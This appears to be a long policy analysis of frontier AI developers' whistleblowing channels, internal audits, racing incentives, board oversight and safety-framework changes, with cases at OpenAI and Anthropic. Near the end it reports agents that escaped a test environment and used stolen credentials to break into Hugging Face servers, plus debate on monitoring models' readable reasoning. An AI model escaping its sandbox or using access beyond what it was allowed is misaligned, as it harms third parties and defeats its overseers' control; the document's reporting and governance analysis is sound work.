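AIWI argues that reporting procedures contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries, such as the brewer Heineken, publish theirs. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it kept its policy private because the policy applies only to xAI employees. This reason is weak because people considering a job at xAI might want to read the policy first. A company might more plausibly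 worry that a dismissed employee would quote a published promise in court.

At a small company, Level 2 may let colleagues guess who made a complaint, for example if the company reports that it received two safety complaints last year and rejected one. Publishing totals for several years at a time would reduce that risk.

The Information, a technology news site, reports that one unnamed company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

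Anthropic released a partial whistleblowing policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published theirs that month, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

### OpenAI's two procedures

In its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January, OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against anyone working for it, including contractors and interns, who raises a concern in good faith. Good faith means a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Staff may report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first.

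People can report concerns within OpenAI by name or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous service the company introduced in April 2024. The compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with people who report anonymously. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify senders, although the content of a report may still reveal who they are.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking the company's AI safety policies. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people, decides whether a breach occurred, and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. After some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may contact the person who made the report again 30 to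 45 days later to ask whether they have suffered for reporting. It may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations.

At OpenAI, a safety concern is a good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, for example because safeguards are inadequate or the company has not complied with its safety framework. OpenAI does not consider its review of such a concern a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the team can close the matter. If not, the team can take it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

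The compliance team checks how the company made a decision rather than whether the decision was safe. If an engineer reports that a summary for the board left out a failed test for biological weapons risk, her complaint should succeed under this procedure because the directors plainly lacked information. If an engineer objects to releasing a model that can help someone attack a hospital, the complaint might fail if the executives read the same test results and decided to go ahead. One argument for this design is that compliance staff cannot settle technical disputes and experts often disagree in good faith. But unless the team chooses to involve the board's committee, nobody independent of management judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

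It can also be hard to tell which procedure applies. Deliberately skipping a required test is misconduct, which calls for an investigation, while forgetting the test is a safety concern, which calls only for a review. An engineer who notices that the test is missing usually can't tell which happened, and neither can the compliance team until it investigates.

The time limits apply only to misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review has ended but sets no deadline, even though the launch may be days away.

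AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy and found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI it was already working on the revision when the recommendations arrived. The new policy's separate category for safety concerns is an improvement, because OpenAI (2024) listed AI safety only under violations of law or company policy. Transformer had criticised the earlier arrangement for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The compliance team now coordinates reports, but AIWI finds it unclear how independent that team is of lawyers and executives.

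The new policy gives an employee who disagrees with the outcome no way to appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It also does not commit the company to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may do these things without having written them into the policy. The policy appears to go further than the law in one respect, because all staff can use the anonymous line, not only those who work on catastrophic risk.

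Employees may find it hard to enforce the promise not to retaliate. AIWI warns that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will, and that an internal policy creates no legal rights unless it explicitly does so. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how an employer would normally describe its reasons for dismissing a whistleblower.

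OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Staff may still go to an outside authority, but a third-party evaluator is not one, so the policy, like most of the laws, does not protect unauthorised disclosure to evaluators.

AIWI advises staff at any frontier developer to see an independent lawyer before they report a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This figure may overstate the danger of reporting internally. Most whistleblowers report internally first, including three-quarters of those who received SEC awards, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if every route were equally risky. Employers also can't retaliate for a confidential report to a regulator if they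 never learn of it.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company handles other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) appeared. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, the company whose data Stubben and Welch studied. Research partners and outside evaluators can apparently use the channel too, which would give them a route that most whistleblower laws do not protect.

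Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about the officer go to the company's president. An officer who knows the framework well can recognise a breach and correct it quickly. But the officer is also an executive, so the channel lacks the independence from management that Ganz and Koch recommend. An employee who reports that the company is not following its framework is reporting to the person responsible for compliance. If the officer and the president had approved the disputed decision together, the employee might reasonably doubt that either would judge the complaint fairly.

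If Anthropic removed the framework's commitment to run a certain test, an employee could no longer use this policy to report that the company had skipped the test.

Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with the policy and carry out internal and external reviews, which AIWI considers a first among frontier developers. If it regularly published the results, it could become the first AI company to reach Level 2. It had already given METR some informal information about how much staff used the system.

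AIWI also praises Anthropic for being the first to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. This is generous, because SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, was due to take effect two weeks later. But the law does not require them to publish a policy, so Anthropic did more than it had to. AIWI still marked Anthropic "No" for Level 1 in its table in June 2026, perhaps because the policy is only partial.

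### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. Because they are listed companies, their audit committees must also oversee a procedure for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. An engineer could use a general reporting channel to report a dangerous model. But she could not learn from a general code whether the company counts a danger that breaks no law as a valid concern, or whether the person who reads her report will understand a test of dangerous capabilities.

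AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked the quality of Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. Trillium Asset Management, an investor, has called on Google to have its whistleblower policies reviewed. Neither the evaluation nor Trillium's request was specifically about AI safety. Microsoft was not among the six companies in AIWI's campaign.

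For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks companies who has primary responsibility for whistleblowing. In its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (November 2025), two answers listed all three of the board or its audit committee, the legal or compliance department, and human resources. Another listed only the legal or compliance department. An employee might welcome the board's involvement, but if three bodies share primary responsibility, each may leave a difficult case to the others.

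These answers come from the companies themselves, and even when a company describes its protections accurately, its managers may ignore them. In the same edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that Anthropic had described its protections in the survey but had not yet published its policy.

### Whether anyone audits AI risk

The existence of a general internal audit team at a listed company does not show that the team has audited AI safety. For example, a team that reviews Alphabet's payments to suppliers could also review Google DeepMind's release decisions, but it may not have done so.

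Even the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules do not require a company to audit model safety. American securities rules make listed companies describe how their boards oversee risk, but not publish their internal audit plans or findings. If OpenAI listed its shares in New York, investors would learn more about its board committees, but not necessarily whether anyone had audited its tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

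In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can challenge a particular judgement.

Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

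Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. It would get 54% overall and 75% on risk governance, which includes audit, board oversight and whether staff feel able to speak up. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and the gap between the median and the best available practice was wider there than in any other part of the evaluation. This suggests that companies could improve their governance by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

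Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in each company's framework, so a company whose auditors examined every release would still score 0% on internal audit if its framework did not mention them. A company could also get credit for promising an audit that it never carried out. The scores reflect the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and they involve judgement. The standard comes from SaferAI, which also carried out the evaluation, and another organisation might weight the criteria differently.

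California law may discourage companies from mentioning their auditors. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise against promising quarterly audits in it. Future scores could then fall even if companies did more auditing.

Published documents can also go out of date quickly. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave the team's duties to other groups. If that is correct, older documents would mislead readers about who checks OpenAI's catastrophic risks.

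### The White House accord after September 2026

Microsoft did not sign the White House accord of September 2026, in which signatories promised an internal checking team, outside audits and board oversight. Under the text quoted by The Western Journal, each signatory's board committee hears from both the teams that run the controls and the auditors who check them. Directors could then compare management's account with an independent one, as Schuett proposes.

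The signatories left most of the detail for later. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If the companies write the standards themselves, they will have a reason to choose ones they already meet. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside firms are an early step towards carrying out the accord, though they concern the external auditor, not the internal team. Without revealing anything about its models, a company could show that it has set up the internal team by publishing the team's mandate, who its leader reports to, and who can dismiss the leader.

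The government has also begun its own review. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. If that period runs from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. It could examine whether companies have kept their promises, but its stated subject is much wider.

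### What experts think companies should do

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 proposed practices. One of these was an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that reports to the board. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should have third parties audit their models.

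Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) supported third-party audits. If all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, support would have been 50 out of 92, or 54%. That is very unlikely, but people who care about safety practices were probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about them. The researchers also chose whom to invite, so the result describes selected experts and not the whole field. Agreeing with a practice in principle is also easy when nobody has to pay for it or delay a release. Stelling and colleagues included some of the practices these experts supported in their criteria, and the low scores show how far companies' written commitments had fallen behind expert opinion two years later.

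### What staff say about reporting channels

AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and says a large share did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. These remarks help explain why an employee might not use a channel that seems well designed. AIWI gives no sample size, so it is unclear how common such fears are. People who agree to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers may also have more complaints than their colleagues.

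*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared damage to their reputations. Even if the finding is representative, workers who stay silent in meetings might still report their concerns anonymously.

A more systematic survey by AIWI, designed with Coventry University, is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what would stop them, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they would use. It takes five minutes, plus ten for an optional extension. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank the companies.

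Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI checks indirectly that respondents work at these companies. It controls some of the routes by which people reach the survey, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory or suspicious responses. These checks should catch a careless impostor, but a former employee could probably pass them. Respondents also don't have to name their employer, so AIWI may be unable to tell whether distrust is general or comes mostly from one company. AIWI promises on the survey page not to collect metadata, but seems to contradict this by mentioning that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might make nervous employees want an explanation before taking part.

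Checking the identity of survey respondents does not correct for the bias that arises when some employees choose not to reply. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and 600 of them, or 30%, distrust its reporting channel. If 10% of the distrustful employees answer a survey but only 3% of the others do, there will be 60 replies from distrustful employees and 42 from everyone else. Distrust would then appear to be 59%, almost twice the true figure. But fear could also keep distrustful employees from answering. If only 2% of them replied, and 6% of the others, distrust would appear to be about 13%.

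A developer could get a better answer by having an outside organisation survey all its staff and publishing the response rate with the results. AIWI lists such surveys among the evidence it wants from companies at Level 2. It would be more useful to ask about specific experience than about trust alone, such as whether staff had seen a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, and what happened next. If 100 employees had seen a problem and only 20 had reported it, the board would have good reason to doubt the reporting channel, regardless of the company's written policy.

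## How commercial pressure has weakened internal checks

A frontier AI developer can appoint auditors, open a reporting channel and publish a safety framework, then weaken all of them without breaking any law. Often nobody plans this. Employees own shares that may lose value if a release is delayed, executives may set the auditors' budget, and the company writes the safety standard it has to meet.

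### How money reaches auditors and employees

Employees usually earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting. Suppose an engineer receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns in protest after one year, she gives up $1.5 million, or $3 million if the share price has doubled. She loses this money even if nobody retaliates against her. Her vested shares are safer, but if she can't sell them until the company arranges a sale, she has a reason to stay on good terms with it even after she leaves.

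Before a company sets a launch date, the people who want to release a model have to show that the tests are good enough. Once customers know the date, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who wants another week of testing. They have to justify a delay whose cost is easy to state in dollars, while its benefit is a lower chance of a harm that might never have happened.

Executives can influence auditors without asking them to change a finding, for example by refusing a request for a specialist or promoting the auditors who cause the least trouble. Auditors have good reason to worry about their jobs, since external auditors in Dyck and colleagues' study often lost the client after exposing a fraud.

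A company can also change the rules that auditors check against. Auditors can record a violation when staff skip a test that the safety framework requires, but not if the company deleted the requirement first.

### A model of racing developers

Executives don't have to be dishonest or badly informed for competition to reduce safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016, show this with a simple mathematical model:

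1. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI.
2. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a competitor succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

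The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In practice, they might get there if each cuts back a little on safety in response to the others.

When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × se/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning is 1/n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

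Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

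Lower enmity reduces the danger, and so does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually increase the danger and, surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leading team can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity. If its safety level were higher, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of zero allows a safety level of zero.

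The percentages follow from the chosen inputs and are not forecasts. The model assumes that more safety always means less speed, that all teams mind losing equally, and that there are no regulators, courts or customers. It also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally. The model therefore can't prove that real developers cut safety because they are racing.

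In the model, each team is also a single decision-maker, with no board, auditors or whistleblowers. The teams choose the risk knowingly, so directors in their position could receive an accurate audit report and still approve the release.

Theoretical models differ on how much the danger of a disaster would restrain a race. In the earlier model, e measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so if the disaster becomes worse and losing does not, e falls and the teams take more care. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead finds that players race however large the shared catastrophe is. A company that holds back would still suffer if a competitor caused the catastrophe, so restraint offers it limited protection.

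*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may not be in a racer's own interest, because people may overestimate what the winner gains and because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, good information is more valuable than it is in the model, because a board that understood the risks would have a selfish reason to slow down.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

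OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. Six months later, Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, Fortune (2024) reported. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

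*Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) quotes the former board member as saying that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

This is one director's account of a bitter dispute. Failing to mention a launch is also less serious than giving false information about safety. After a law firm reviewed the events, OpenAI said in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety.

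If Toner is right, an internal audit function could have helped. Auditors could have listed the safety processes, checked whether staff followed them, and reported their findings without going through Altman. Toner said Altman had an innocuous explanation for each incident, which helps explain why the board took so long to act. If auditors had kept a written record, it would have been easier to judge the incidents together.

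But some information still reached the board. Executives had told the directors that they could not trust Altman, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. The directors believed they knew enough to dismiss him and did so, but employees revolted and demanded his return. Within days, three directors had resigned and Altman was chief executive again.

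Staff and investors both had financial reasons to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to staff who followed him, which made the employees' threat to leave credible. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its job offers could help leave the directors in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

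Nobody can say how much of the revolt was about money. Many employees may have admired Altman, or resented a board that dismissed him with so little explanation. An audit report showing that executives had misdescribed the safety processes might have persuaded some of them to support the board, but it would not have protected the value of their shares or stopped Microsoft from offering them jobs. Better information would have strengthened the directors' case, but they also needed enough support to keep their seats after acting on it.

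### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported, as quoted by Willison, that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned and was probably worth millions of dollars.

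The ban on mentioning the agreement made the threat more effective. Current OpenAI employees could not learn from former colleagues what would happen to them if they left. Outsiders might also have taken the lack of criticism from former staff as a good sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement, with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Futurism wrote that this seems to contradict Kokotajlo's account of having to give up his equity. Both could be true if he reasonably believed the written threat to cancel it and the company had not yet carried it out. Either way, the threat could silence people, because anyone deciding whether to sign had to assume OpenAI meant it.

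Altman apologised and said, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then published documents he had signed that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they make it harder to dismiss the provision as a minor clause in paperwork he had no part in.

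OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, according to a memo quoted by Windows Central. OpenAI announced only after the Vox report that it would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and release former employees from existing ones.

An auditor with no technical knowledge of AI could have found this problem in an afternoon by reading one exit agreement from the company's files. Kwon's memo suggests that people inside the company did find it, so the harder part was getting the company to act. An auditor with direct access to the board could at least have asked the directors whether they knew how the company was keeping its former employees quiet.

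OpenAI's promise never to cancel vested equity does not guarantee that former employees can sell it. If a company can decide who takes part in its share sales, it can exclude its critics and still keep that promise. A complete promise would also give former employees the same right to sell as current ones, whatever they have said about the company.

Lawyers for OpenAI staff complained to the SEC about the agreements in July 2024. The SEC normally investigates in private, and no penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to be public. Press coverage had led the company to drop the non-disparagement terms before the complaint became known.

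Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to forbid anyone from disclosing that such a clause exists.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework

The same document no longer contains its best-known pledge. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing the development and deployment of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such general commitment. The chief executive and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in *TIME*.

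Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original version of the company's pledge let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this exception to cover cases where a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

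Anthropic's main reason for the change resembles the argument of the racing model. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

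In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone, and a RAND report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

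Williams and Freund report another justification for the policy change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict rule can therefore distort the evidence that an auditor relies on. Removing these consequences may make risk assessments more honest, but it also gives the company one less reason to act on them.

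Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | What an auditor would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | How large the lead is |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Delay as needed until it at least matches them | How good the competitors' safeguards are |
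| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Whether the costs are comparable |

The table does not cover a close race against competitors with weak safeguards, which is where commercial pressure is strongest. An April 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that pausing remained possible in other cases, and the July version says that the company "would strongly consider" pausing. Auditors could check whether executives had considered a pause, but they could not report a breach if the executives decided against one.

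The rewrite also changed what counts as a breach. The previous version required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. If Anthropic had built such a model without making the case, an auditor could have reported that as a serious breach in January 2026 but not in March. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions would not fill the gap, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

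Taking the matter to the board would not help either, because the board approved the new rules. Auditors are more useful before such a vote, when they could show directors which past and planned decisions would come out differently under the new rules and check the evidence for management's claims about competitors. The auditors should be independent of the people proposing the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and that officer also decides how to interpret it.

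The rewrite did not necessarily make Anthropic less safe. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but came to see it more favourably. The company kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. If the company justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other developers create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a pledge the company would not honour.

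They also see drawbacks. Breaking the pledge would have attracted public scrutiny, whereas a report that admits to a high risk but defends the release will probably attract less. Other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open. And Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. I find their case for honesty persuasive, but it supports dropping only the promises that the company could not keep. As they point out, Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for safety work.

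Later revisions strengthened one check and weakened another. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other cleared staff still get a version with minimal redactions, but fewer people can now notice if a redaction hides something important.

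The rewrite did not necessarily change Anthropic's legal duties, because the company uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with laws such as California's SB 53.

### Commercial reasons to want an audit

Competition can also improve safety practices. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Developers don't want to look careless next to their competitors, but competition was probably not the only cause, since governments were also asking for safety policies. Anthropic also says its policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

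The effect of reputation seems to weaken as safety gets more expensive. Anthropic says it could afford the safeguards it has adopted so far but might not manage later ones alone. Its promise to match a competitor's better safeguard applies only if the cost is similar or lower. An internal audit team is cheap compared with a pause, so concern for its reputation may be enough to make a company set one up, but is less likely to make it accept a finding that delays a major release.

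A company that lists on the New York Stock Exchange must have internal auditors, though these auditors may never look at model safety. A listing would also let employees sell vested shares on the open market, which would take away much of the company's power over former staff. But public shareholders expect regular growth, and a delayed release could lower the share price within hours.

Large customers have bargaining power. For example, Anthropic has announced an alliance with KPMG, one of the biggest accounting firms, that gives more than 276,000 KPMG employees access to its Claude models. A customer that depends this heavily on a model has good reason to ask how the developer manages risk. But customers worry mainly about harm to themselves, such as leaked data or wrong answers, and less about whether the model could help someone else build a weapon. KPMG also sells audit services, so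 it would have a conflict of interest if Anthropic hired it to do internal audits.

Insurers could require an audit as a condition of cover, or charge less to companies that have one. But their interest in catastrophes is limited. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million. The insurer would want auditors to look for frequent, moderate losses and would gain little from searching for rare disasters. There is little public evidence that insurers have made any frontier developer hire auditors.

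Shareholders' losses are similarly limited to what they invested. An investor with shares in several developers has somewhat better incentives. It gains little when one overtakes another, so its "enmity" in the racing model is close to zero. It also loses heavily if an accident damages the whole industry. Some investors do ask about internal checks, as Trillium did when it called for a review of Google's whistleblower policies. But in November 2023, OpenAI's largest investor offered a job to the chief executive the board had just dismissed.

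Investors and customers would strengthen the demand for audits by putting it in their contracts. They could require the developer to have its release decisions audited, and to tell them if it dismisses the chief audit executive or weakens its safety framework.

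## Dismissals and public resignations of safety staff

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know about a company from its staff, so it matters whether staff can talk to them safely. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its main technical contact for an outside investigation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were searching for information they needed for a task. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, says the attack lasted more than two days and involved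 hundreds of agents.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, which cites The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the employees reported the problem early and to people with the power to fix it. They needed someone above the executives who could decide whether the schedule justified the risk, and anonymity would not have given them that.

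In October OpenAI replayed the incident with new monitoring software, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The result gives the two employees some support, although an attack is easier to catch when the software's designers already know what happened.

After the break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, six days of access, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened inside the company. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from the visitors. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry and made Korbak the technical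 contact. METR's report, published in late August, revealed the scale of the attack but described the investigation as "brief".

METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, on contract to help read the agents' logs. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Greenblatt was also campaigning on how AI companies design their models. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it to catch misbehaviour. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. By August, Mikita Balesni, another OpenAI safety researcher, had written a similar proposal with colleagues. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version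 without company secrets.

Greenblatt was therefore reading OpenAI's records for METR while campaigning to influence OpenAI's research. An employee could properly tell him some things for the investigation that would have been improper to share for the campaign.

### The dismissals and the two accounts

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

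| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation; keeping models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
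| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

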